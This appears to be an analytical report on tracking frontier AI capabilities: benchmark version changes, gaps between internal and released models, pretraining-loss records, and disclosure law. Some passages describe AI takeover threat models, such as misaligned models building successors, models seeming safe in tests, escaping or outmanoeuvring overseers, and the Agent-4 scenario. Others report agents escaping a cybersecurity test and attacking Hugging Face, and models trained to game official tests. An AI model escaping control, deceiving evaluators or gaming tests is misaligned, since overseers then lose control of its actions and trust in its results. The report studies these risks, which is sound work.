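Artificial Analysis published Fable 5's score of 64.9 on 9 June under v4.0. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched v4.1, which gave more weight to long tasks that models carry out alone, replaced two tests with harder ones and dropped IFBench. Fable 5's score fell to 60. The model was suspended at the time, so Artificial Analysis had probably run the new tests before the suspension. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced v4.1.1, which changed the grader for three tests and updated another test. It reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point. The leading models' scores changed a little more,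 and Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 at 62 on 1 September.

The scores of four models show how the changes continued. All are at maximum effort, and the dates show when Artificial Analysis published the scores:

| Model | v4.0, 9 June | v4.1, June–July | v4.1.1, 1 September | v4.3, September | v5.0, by 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 62 | 50 | None found on its page |
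| Claude Opus 5 | Not released | 61 | 63 | 51 | Not given here |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not released | 59 | 61 | 47 | Not given here |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not released | Not released | 66 | 53 | 49 |

The July figures come from *Opus 5* (2026) and the v5.0 score from *Claude Fable 5.1*, both by Artificial Analysis. By November the company had dropped or revised all nine tests in v4.1.

A reader who ignored the versions could mistake progress for a slight decline. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. But Fable 5.1 scored only 49 on v5.0, so the newer model was about 16 points better on nearly the same tests.

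A fixed correction would not solve the problem, because models' scores don't all fall by the same amount. Between v4.1.1 and v4.3, Fable 5 and Opus 5 each lost 12 points, Fable 5.1 lost 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol therefore grew from one point to three. The order can change as well. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on v4.2 but tied with it on v4.3, although neither model had improved. For v4.3, Artificial Analysis had made the coding test harder and replaced a banking test with a broader one.

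Comparisons are safest within a single version. If an article gives a score without the version, the publication date usually identifies it, although dates in September 2026 need extra care. Raschka (2026), who runs an online gallery of model designs, stores the scores for each version separately and never fills a gap with an older score. This is sound practice, but it leaves many gaps. On 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models he could match to an Artificial Analysis page had a score on v5.0.

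Models can disappear from a series while they are still on sale. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Fable 5*, the Portuguese version of its page for the model, marked Fable 5 as superseded in November and showed a dash instead of an index score, although three providers still offered the model. Someone who wants to connect Fable 5 to the v5 models may have to pay for the tests.

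There were good reasons for the revisions. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that frontier models had advanced too quickly for it to wait for v5. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40%. The newest and hardest tests help a business choose a model today, but a tracker studying a whole year would have been better served if the company had also kept running v4.0 on a few leading models.

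### Choosing how to connect old and new results

Rerunning old models on the new test gives the most direct comparison, but it requires the old model's exact snapshot, not just an alias, and it costs money for results that few customers want. Even a successful rerun may reveal little if the new test is so hard that old models score close to zero, because a model at 1% and one ten times weaker look alike. Older models may also work poorly with modern test software for reasons that have little to do with ability, as METR's difficulty with GPT-3.5 suggests.

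A cheaper approach is to run a few anchor models on every version of a test. Artificial Analysis does something like this for tests that use Elo ratings, in which judges compare two models' work and the winner gains points from the loser. These ratings are relative, so they can drift as new models are added. Opus 5's rating on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, fell from 1,861 in July to 1,824 at the start of September. Artificial Analysis has since anchored that scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1,600, and the scale of another test, AA-Briefcase, by fixing GPT-5.5's at 1,000.

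Anchors fail when the developer retires them or when they become too weak to be informative. Relying on a single anchor is also risky because its quirks affect every comparison. When METR moved from its old software to Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell by a third, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly. If METR had used only GPT-4o as an anchor, it would have concluded that Inspect lowered horizons by a third. For tests in which judges compare finished documents, a tester can save the anchor's documents and keep using them after the model is gone, as long as the tasks and judges stay the same.

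Using an open-weight model as the anchor removes the risk that the anchor will be retired. Artificial Analysis chose an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family to play the customer in an earlier customer-service test partly so that the same checkpoint would stay available. But open models trail the frontier by several months, so they work better for linking tests of medium difficulty than for linking the hardest ones. Testers also have to keep the set-up the same each time they run an open anchor, and they can't use it to see how a closed product's safeguards have changed.

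Statistical linking can use incomplete data and does not require any one model to stay available for years, because it can link model A to model B, B to C, and so on. But each link adds error, and the method assumes that both tests measure the same ability. If the old test was mostly school mathematics and the new one is mostly office work, B may be unusually good at one of them, and the calculation will count that as a difference in the tests' difficulty.

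These methods work best together, and all of them are easier while the old model is still available. METR ran GPT-4-32k and o1-preview on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models, even though METR had not finished moving to the new software. A notice period of two or three months is long enough for METR's usual one to two weeks of testing, but only if the replacement test is ready before the old model is withdrawn.

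## Estimating what has been built but not released

A series of capability results from public models ends at the newest release. When that model comes out, the developer's staff may already have been using a stronger one for months. Forecasters want to know how far ahead the stronger model is, partly because developers use their own models to help build the next ones.

### Four dates for one model

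A tracker could plot a model at any of four dates: when its training ended, when the developer's staff first used it, when anyone else first used it, or when it went on general release. Epoch AI uses release dates in its public index.

A lab can start using a model internally months before it makes a model of the same class generally available. Anthropic put the first version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The first generally available model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, came out 105 days later.

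| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 24 February | 0 |
| METR tests an early version | March | 5 to 35 |
| Anthropic announces the model, which Glasswing partners already have | 7 April | 42 |
| Fable 5 goes on general sale | 9 June | 105 |

Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are different models, so the 105 days measure how long Anthropic's customers waited for a model of that class. Anthropic had time to improve on the February version before it released Fable 5. Even after the release, Fable 5's safeguards kept most of the underlying model's biology and hacking ability from the public. For general capability, some people waited less, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was on sale from April and scores within a point of Fable 5 on Epoch's index.

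Dating models by first internal use instead of release changes the slope of a capability trend only if the delay between the two dates changes. Suppose a developer releases two models a year apart and the second scores 12 points higher, a rate of 12 points a year. If staff had used each model for 30 days before its release, the internal dates would also be a year apart and the rate would be the same. If staff had used the first for 30 days and the second for 105, the internal dates would be only 290 days apart and the rate would be about 15 points a year. When delays lengthen, release dates therefore make progress look slower than it is inside the company.

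The date of first internal use is usually best for estimating how fast a developer is advancing. The date of general release is better for studying effects on the public, and the date of first outside use matters for judging how much of a head start selected defenders had. The end of training is the natural date for studying training methods, but it can be hard to define because a developer may keep adjusting a model until launch.

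### What outsiders can learn about a hidden model

System cards can supply dates and test scores, but they usually appear with a release, so they describe hidden models only in retrospect. The scores may also be hard to compare with public ones. Anthropic, for example, calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores at Mythos Preview, warns that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for the tests it uses internally, which would inflate its figures relative to Epoch's. The analysis also suggests that Mythos Preview may have been a larger model than its predecessors, in which case part of the jump would be a one-time gain.

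An announced result is firmer evidence, but it shows only that a model could do a particular thing by a particular date. In summer 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August while planning to hold the olympiad model back for months. GPT-5 was therefore not the limit of OpenAI's mathematical ability, even at launch.

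*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, describes a more dramatic case, in which an Anthropic mathematician working with an unreleased research version of Claude presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, but they cannot tell from it how much of the work the model did, how the model would do on ordinary tasks, or how often it fails at problems of similar difficulty.

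Staff statements are broader but less precise. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. That many sources make a substantial gap credible, but "far more powerful" cannot be converted into months or points. Anonymous employees who want their company to slow down also have a reason to stress the danger. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Neither spokesperson gave the size of the gap.

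Invited evaluations can measure several internal models on one scale, which the other sources don't do. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at a level equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

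METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Measured by AECI, the rate was an estimated 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

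Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

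METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

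### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors judge the company's position. He published them because he wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

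Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

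Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at point $i$. A lower loss means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Since $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

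*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's tests of 13 models on one fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The paper fits two straight lines to the losses, meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the unreleased model, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

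The ratio partly reflects how slowly loss fell in the earlier period. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, as much as the first line falls in three and a half years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The exception was the unusually large GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5.

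That flat stretch is also the best reason not to infer capability directly from loss. GPT-5.2 scores about 27 points above the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index, a very large advance, with almost no improvement in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. A tracker who knew only an unreleased model's loss could therefore misjudge its capability by more than a year of progress.

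Loss is still useful for tracking one part of development. It doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and OpenAI can measure it before post-training has begun. But the measurement has problems of its own:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.
- The test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it but could not rule it out.
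- Training data affects the result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, declined to compare models by loss on a fixed dataset because they had trained them on different data. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's could predict that code better without being better at anything else.
- Developers could manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a capable model which never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one.

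The dates in OpenAI's chart also add uncertainty, because it plots models by release or evaluation date, while a model's pretraining loss is settled earlier, when pretraining ends. If OpenAI moved from pretraining to release faster in 2026 than before, the chart would exaggerate the acceleration.

The acceleration itself may also have a different cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied all the research it had accumulated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the model dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. This account fits the flat stretch well and is at least as plausible as the idea that AI suddenly made pretraining research seven times faster.

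If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the fall in loss should slow once it has used up its backlog. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, a developer would need five to six months to get there from 0.76. A much longer wait would be evidence that OpenAI was mostly catching up.

Anthropic followed with its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Loss falls over time on both companies' curves, but the curves cannot show which company is ahead because they do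 not use a shared test set.

### How large the gap is, and whether it is growing

The few published estimates for 2026 mostly come from one chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic, which plots internal snapshots beside public models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used this chart to calculate the daily gap between Anthropic's internal and public capabilities from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market.

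An average doesn't show how much the gap moved. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compares two internal snapshots on the same chart with public models from the same dates. The snapshots differed from those models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the post's rate of 29 points a year. Brinton's 5 points would be about two months at that rate. The gap grows while a developer holds a model back and shrinks when it releases one, so its size on a single day is weak evidence of the trend.

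Both estimates depend on Anthropic's index and on the internal snapshots that METR could show, and they don't cover OpenAI or Google. Nobody appears to have published a comparable daily series for 2025, so only a few cases are available for comparison. OpenAI previewed o3 about four months before it released a different model under that name, and it kept the olympiad model unreleased for months. The 105 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were therefore not clearly longer than the delays of 2025.

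The capability gap between internal and released models has probably widened. If Anthropic now gains 29 points a year and that is 1.9 times its earlier rate, a 105-day delay used to correspond to about four points of progress and now corresponds to about eight. This estimate is at least as uncertain as METR's ratio, but it agrees with what the employees told Axios, and OpenAI's loss record also shows its internal model ahead of GPT-6.2.

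Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delays to grow too. A public release needs classifiers, user interfaces, legal work and training for tasks such as making presentations, none of which a company needs to use a model for its own research. As the value of getting to the next model first rises, companies give up more by spending resources on this work. Patel also thinks that companies may fear a political reaction to each new release. These arguments about incentives are reasonable, but they are a forecast, and revenue from customers is still a strong reason to release.

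Public data can reveal an acceleration even when the newest models are hidden. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is visible in Epoch's ordinary index, without AECI or any internal model. OpenAI's pace had similarly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the same change arriving later, rather than a result of AI doing the research. Outside trackers did see the acceleration, but some months after Anthropic could have.

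### The argument against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that testing a finished model and holding it back until it is safe may be a mistake unless the developer also slows its own use of the model. The usual case for delay treats public release as the point when a model becomes dangerous.

The argument's premise is that AI companies will use internal models to automate AI research, with each model helping to build a more capable successor. METR's estimates give this some support, although helping with research is still far short of automating it.

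The author next claims that the internal models will determine the goals of later ones. If a model with bad goals, or one loyal to a small group, takes over AI research, it can build successors that share those goals. Once a successor is capable enough to seize power after a public release, it may be too late to prevent this. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario the author uses as an example, a model called Agent-4 automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor to which company and government leaders soon defer. This is the most speculative step in the argument. A successor might not inherit its builder's goals, since people may inspect the training or use other models to check it.

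The post gives four reasons why a company could not simply keep a dangerous model private: the model might appear safe in tests, it might outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, competition would push the company to sell something so useful, and the model might escape or thieves might take its weights. A commenter objected that takeover by an internally deployed model is a much greater danger than takeover by a public one. If the commenter is right, the worry about internal use is stronger and no longer depends on showing that public release is inevitable.

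The remaining premise is that waiting does harm. A wide gap gives society less time to understand the technology, concentrates the best AI in a few hands, and denies people uses that might reduce the danger, such as safety research or tools for better reasoning and coordination. The author thinks that sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of public release. The author therefore tentatively concludes that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

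Patel uses a similar argument to propose that no developer be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. This rule amends a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period before a new model may be used to help develop a stronger one. Patel would accept a version with safeguards as the public release, so releasing Fable 5 could have counted as releasing Mythos. Ignoring Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic could then have started using Mythos for AI research on 7 September 2026, 195 days after it began using Mythos Preview internally.

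Patel's main reason is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor, because the safety problems of public release are a subset of those of AI research. This argument is stronger when a company cannot tell whether its model is deceiving it, since using such a model for internal research would be dangerous. It is weaker when a company withholds a model because strangers could use it for cyberattacks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, since a few thousand supervised employees do not pose the same risk.

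### The case for delay

The risk of misuse is the clearest argument for delaying a release. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse in the short term, but finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because wide use teaches people about the risks and lets more defenders prepare. The effect may also differ by field. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders.

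A delay can also give defenders a lasting advantage if they always have better models than attackers. The author accepts that a permanent gap might be the best strategy against misuse for some years. But it would be very expensive, and a company that broke the pattern would suddenly give everyone much more capable models. Larsen and colleagues call this kind of unreleased capability an "overhang". They note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one, so it is a drawback to weigh but not enough on its own to rule out delay.

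The author thinks the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it helps rival AI developers. Competitors can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers, which brings more powerful AI sooner and narrows the leader's advantage. Safeguards against AI research requests might reduce this effect. An indirect argument for delaying public releases is that the habit might lead companies or governments to delay internal use later.

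The author says the post is less polished than usual and that they could easily change their mind. They suggest that laws imposing duties before public release may do net harm by widening the gap, but are "far from confident" about this.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that someone could measure:

| Disputed point | Evidence that would help | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| How much internal models speed up AI research | Progress per unit of computing and staff time, with and without AI help | Developers, and evaluators they invite |
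| How far delay widens the gap | All four dates for each model, and scores for internal and public models on the same tests | Developers |
| Whether defenders use the time well | Serious flaws that partners fix before general release, and attacks afterwards | Partners and software maintainers |
| How much public access helps rivals | AI research as a share of use, and the gains from training on a model's answers | Developers on both sides |

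Developers could easily publish the four dates, which would settle whether delays are getting longer. It is harder to establish whether a model passes its goals to a successor. Researchers can test this with small models in controlled training, but the results may not apply to a system that runs most of a company's research. No measurement made today could show that a company would fail to contain a model far more capable than any that exists.

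## Judging whether a developer has disclosed enough

Capability trackers depend on developers to disclose when staff first used a model and which safeguards have recently changed, because outside tests cannot reveal either. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, and New York will from 1 January 2027. These rules deal mainly with severe risks, so a developer can comply with all of them and still leave out most of what trackers need.

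### What the law requires

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state columns below follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Most of the European column follows Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

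| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025; signing the code is optional |
| At release | Public report; large developers add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The same | Detailed report to the regulator on models with systemic risk |
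| When a changed model counts as new | When it is "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | The same words | No new-model test; the developer updates its report if changes have "materially undermined" its safety case |
| After such a change | New public report | The same | Updated report to the regulator |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The same | A high-level safety framework |
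| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of the model's life |

Neither state defines "substantially modified". Large developers must instead publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a change is big enough to require a new report. A tracker judging whether an update should have come with a report therefore has to start with the company's own criteria. New York's financial regulator will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act and could use it to set a common standard.

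The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any fine-tuning. Adding a new safety classifier, system prompt or router may therefore not count as modifying the model. For example, Anthropic announced the classifier it added to Fable 5 before the model's July return, but the laws may not have required it to. Developers also rarely publish how much computation they used in training, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the laws cover a cheaper tier.

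The definition of deployment is more helpful. It covers making a model available to any third party for use, so a company can't avoid the public report by selling only to approved customers. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count, which lets developers give METR an early checkpoint without publishing a report.

A public report has to state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) also have to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Neither state requires an exact version identifier, an effort level, a description of the harness or a single general capability score. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for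 five years.

The European code deals better with changes outside a model's weights. Its reasons for updating a report include access to more tools and extra computation during use, either of which can make a model considerably more capable without retraining. But the detailed report goes to the regulator, so the public may learn little from it.

### Models that only the company uses

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared these rules, along with a proposed federal law, and found three gaps in how they cover internal deployment.

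Both state laws require large developers to review risks before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". A model could therefore move from experiments to daily work without a clear point at which the duty begins. The federal proposal formally covers companies that develop models for internal use, but its main penalty is a ban on non-compliant release, which would not affect a company that does not plan to release the model. European law probably does cover internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but that reading is untested.

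Customers want stable versions of a released model, but a company can retrain its internal model every day, so an assessment of the internal model can quickly go out of date. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, yet each change may have been too small to require disclosure under the company's criteria.

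Regulators may not know that an internal model exists, because it may produce none of the user reports, independent tests and press coverage that a public model does. The federal proposal would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know that there was a relevant model. New York's register of large developers helps only partly, because it lists companies and not their models. The confidential summaries also leave out the test data behind them, and neither state has a way to verify them.

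The paper analyses legal texts, so it can't show how regulators will behave. It also somewhat overstates how invisible internal models are. Employees told Axios about more powerful unreleased systems, and METR examined Anthropic's internal snapshots. But those disclosures depended on staff being willing to talk and a company choosing to invite evaluators, which supports the case for legal duties.

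Developers reasonably object to wider reporting because details of an internal model are valuable trade secrets, and a government office that collects them from every leading company becomes a target for thieves. Kwon and Casper accept this but point out that US nuclear inspectors work on site and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing, both under confidentiality rules. Similar arrangements for AI would help regulators directly, but outside trackers would benefit only if the regulator published something, such as the number of internal models above a certain capability.

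From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. New York's equivalent starts a year later. But the definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model's deception materially increases catastrophic risk outside a test designed to provoke that deception. A model that escapes a test environment without hurting anyone may not qualify.

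In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. California has sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests. By the state's account, the company had made only 27 of those cases public, about a third.

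OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord's four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that it leaves room for later legislation.

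The original text set no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment | New public information |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | None promised |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | None promised |
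| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | None promised |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping its commitments | None promised |

The roadmap will help people judge whether a company keeps its promises about safeguards, but it doesn't have to include anything about what the models can do. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

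Audits could still be useful if the companies let the auditors publish even a short statement. An auditor with internal access could confirm in one sentence, without revealing trade secrets, that the version on sale is the one described in the system card. No outsider can currently confirm this. The accord does not require such a statement, so for now researchers gain almost nothing beyond the roadmap.

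### What companies publish in practice

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computation, testing and use. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025, when IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

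Some of the fall came from changes to the index. The researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the averages cover different sets of companies and indicators. The scores are still low, particularly on training data and computation. Abraham and Bucknall note that disclosure after release was also among the weakest areas.

Several companies released major models in 2025 without a system card ready. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch it had not published one at launch because it considered the release experimental. xAI published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after launching the model in July.

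OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not write a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This was partly justified, since OpenAI released the more capable o3 two days later with a card. But it had also published a card for GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-4.1 on Epoch's index, so anyone tracking non-reasoning models had good reason to want one for GPT-4.1 too.

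Google's explanation would be weaker in California today, because a model that customers can use counts as deployed even if the company calls it experimental. Whether OpenAI's explanation held up would depend on whether GPT-4.1 had passed the computation threshold, and OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train the model.

Developers' documents have since become more regular and often much longer. Abraham and Bucknall describe a card of more than 200 pages for Claude Opus 4.7. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the model's refusals and safety results with those of Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting. Trackers' main problem now is connecting these results to the exact system that customers use.

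The type of document can also mislead readers about the size of an advance. OpenAI covered GPT-5.1 in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card and GPT-5.2 in an update to the same card. Yet GPT-5.2 was the largest advance on Epoch's index among the numbered releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The title "addendum" is not evidence that little has changed, though an addendum can be adequate if it repeats the important tests.

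### Proposals for better disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague terms such as "material change" with triggers that someone can measure:

| What changes | Example | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score or refusal rate moves past a threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Behaviour | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
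| Components | The company changes a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or computation budget | Record the change within a set period |

The component rule would help trackers most because it covers changes that the state laws probably don't cover. It would also take little work to follow, since a company presumably already keeps internal records of what it deploys. Anthropic has proposed a narrower rule that would require a company to publish a system card when it releases a new model or adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. That rule would cover a major upgrade but not a classifier that starts blocking harmless coding requests.

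The other two triggers would be more work for developers, who would have to run large test sets after many updates and defend the results to auditors. They would also lose some freedom to fix problems quickly. Abraham and Bucknall expect resistance but note that aircraft and drug manufacturers already follow rules on disclosing changes. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and they acknowledge that companies could train models to stay within limits on the official tests while the models' behavior changes in other areas. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

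Some components, such as the GPT-5 router, change all the time, so a rule that required an entry for every change would produce a log too long to be useful. Trackers would learn more from a weekly summary of how requests were divided between models. A detailed note about a repaired classifier could also show attackers where the old weakness was. The developer could meet most of that security concern by giving the date and the affected subject and leaving out the technical details.

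**Legal protection for benchmarking.** Abraham and Bucknall also propose a safe harbour that would stop providers from using their terms of service against people who test their models in good faith. Testers might have to explain their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. This would cost developers very little money. Developers' strongest objection is that a competitor could pose as a researcher to collect answers for training its own model, though limits on volume would make that harder.

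A strict version of the non-commercial condition could exclude Artificial Analysis, one of the most widely used trackers, because it is a company. It would be better to judge testers by what they do with the answers. Advance notice would be a mistake, because a provider that knew a test was coming could give the tester special treatment. Testers could notify the provider afterwards instead.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how system cards describe tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. The paper draws on consultations with 23 experts and includes a three-page template, which covers what a test measures, how the developer ran and graded it, how people performed on the same tasks, and how the result affected the developer's decisions. These details would let readers judge whether a model scored low because it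 lacked the ability or because the test did not bring it out.

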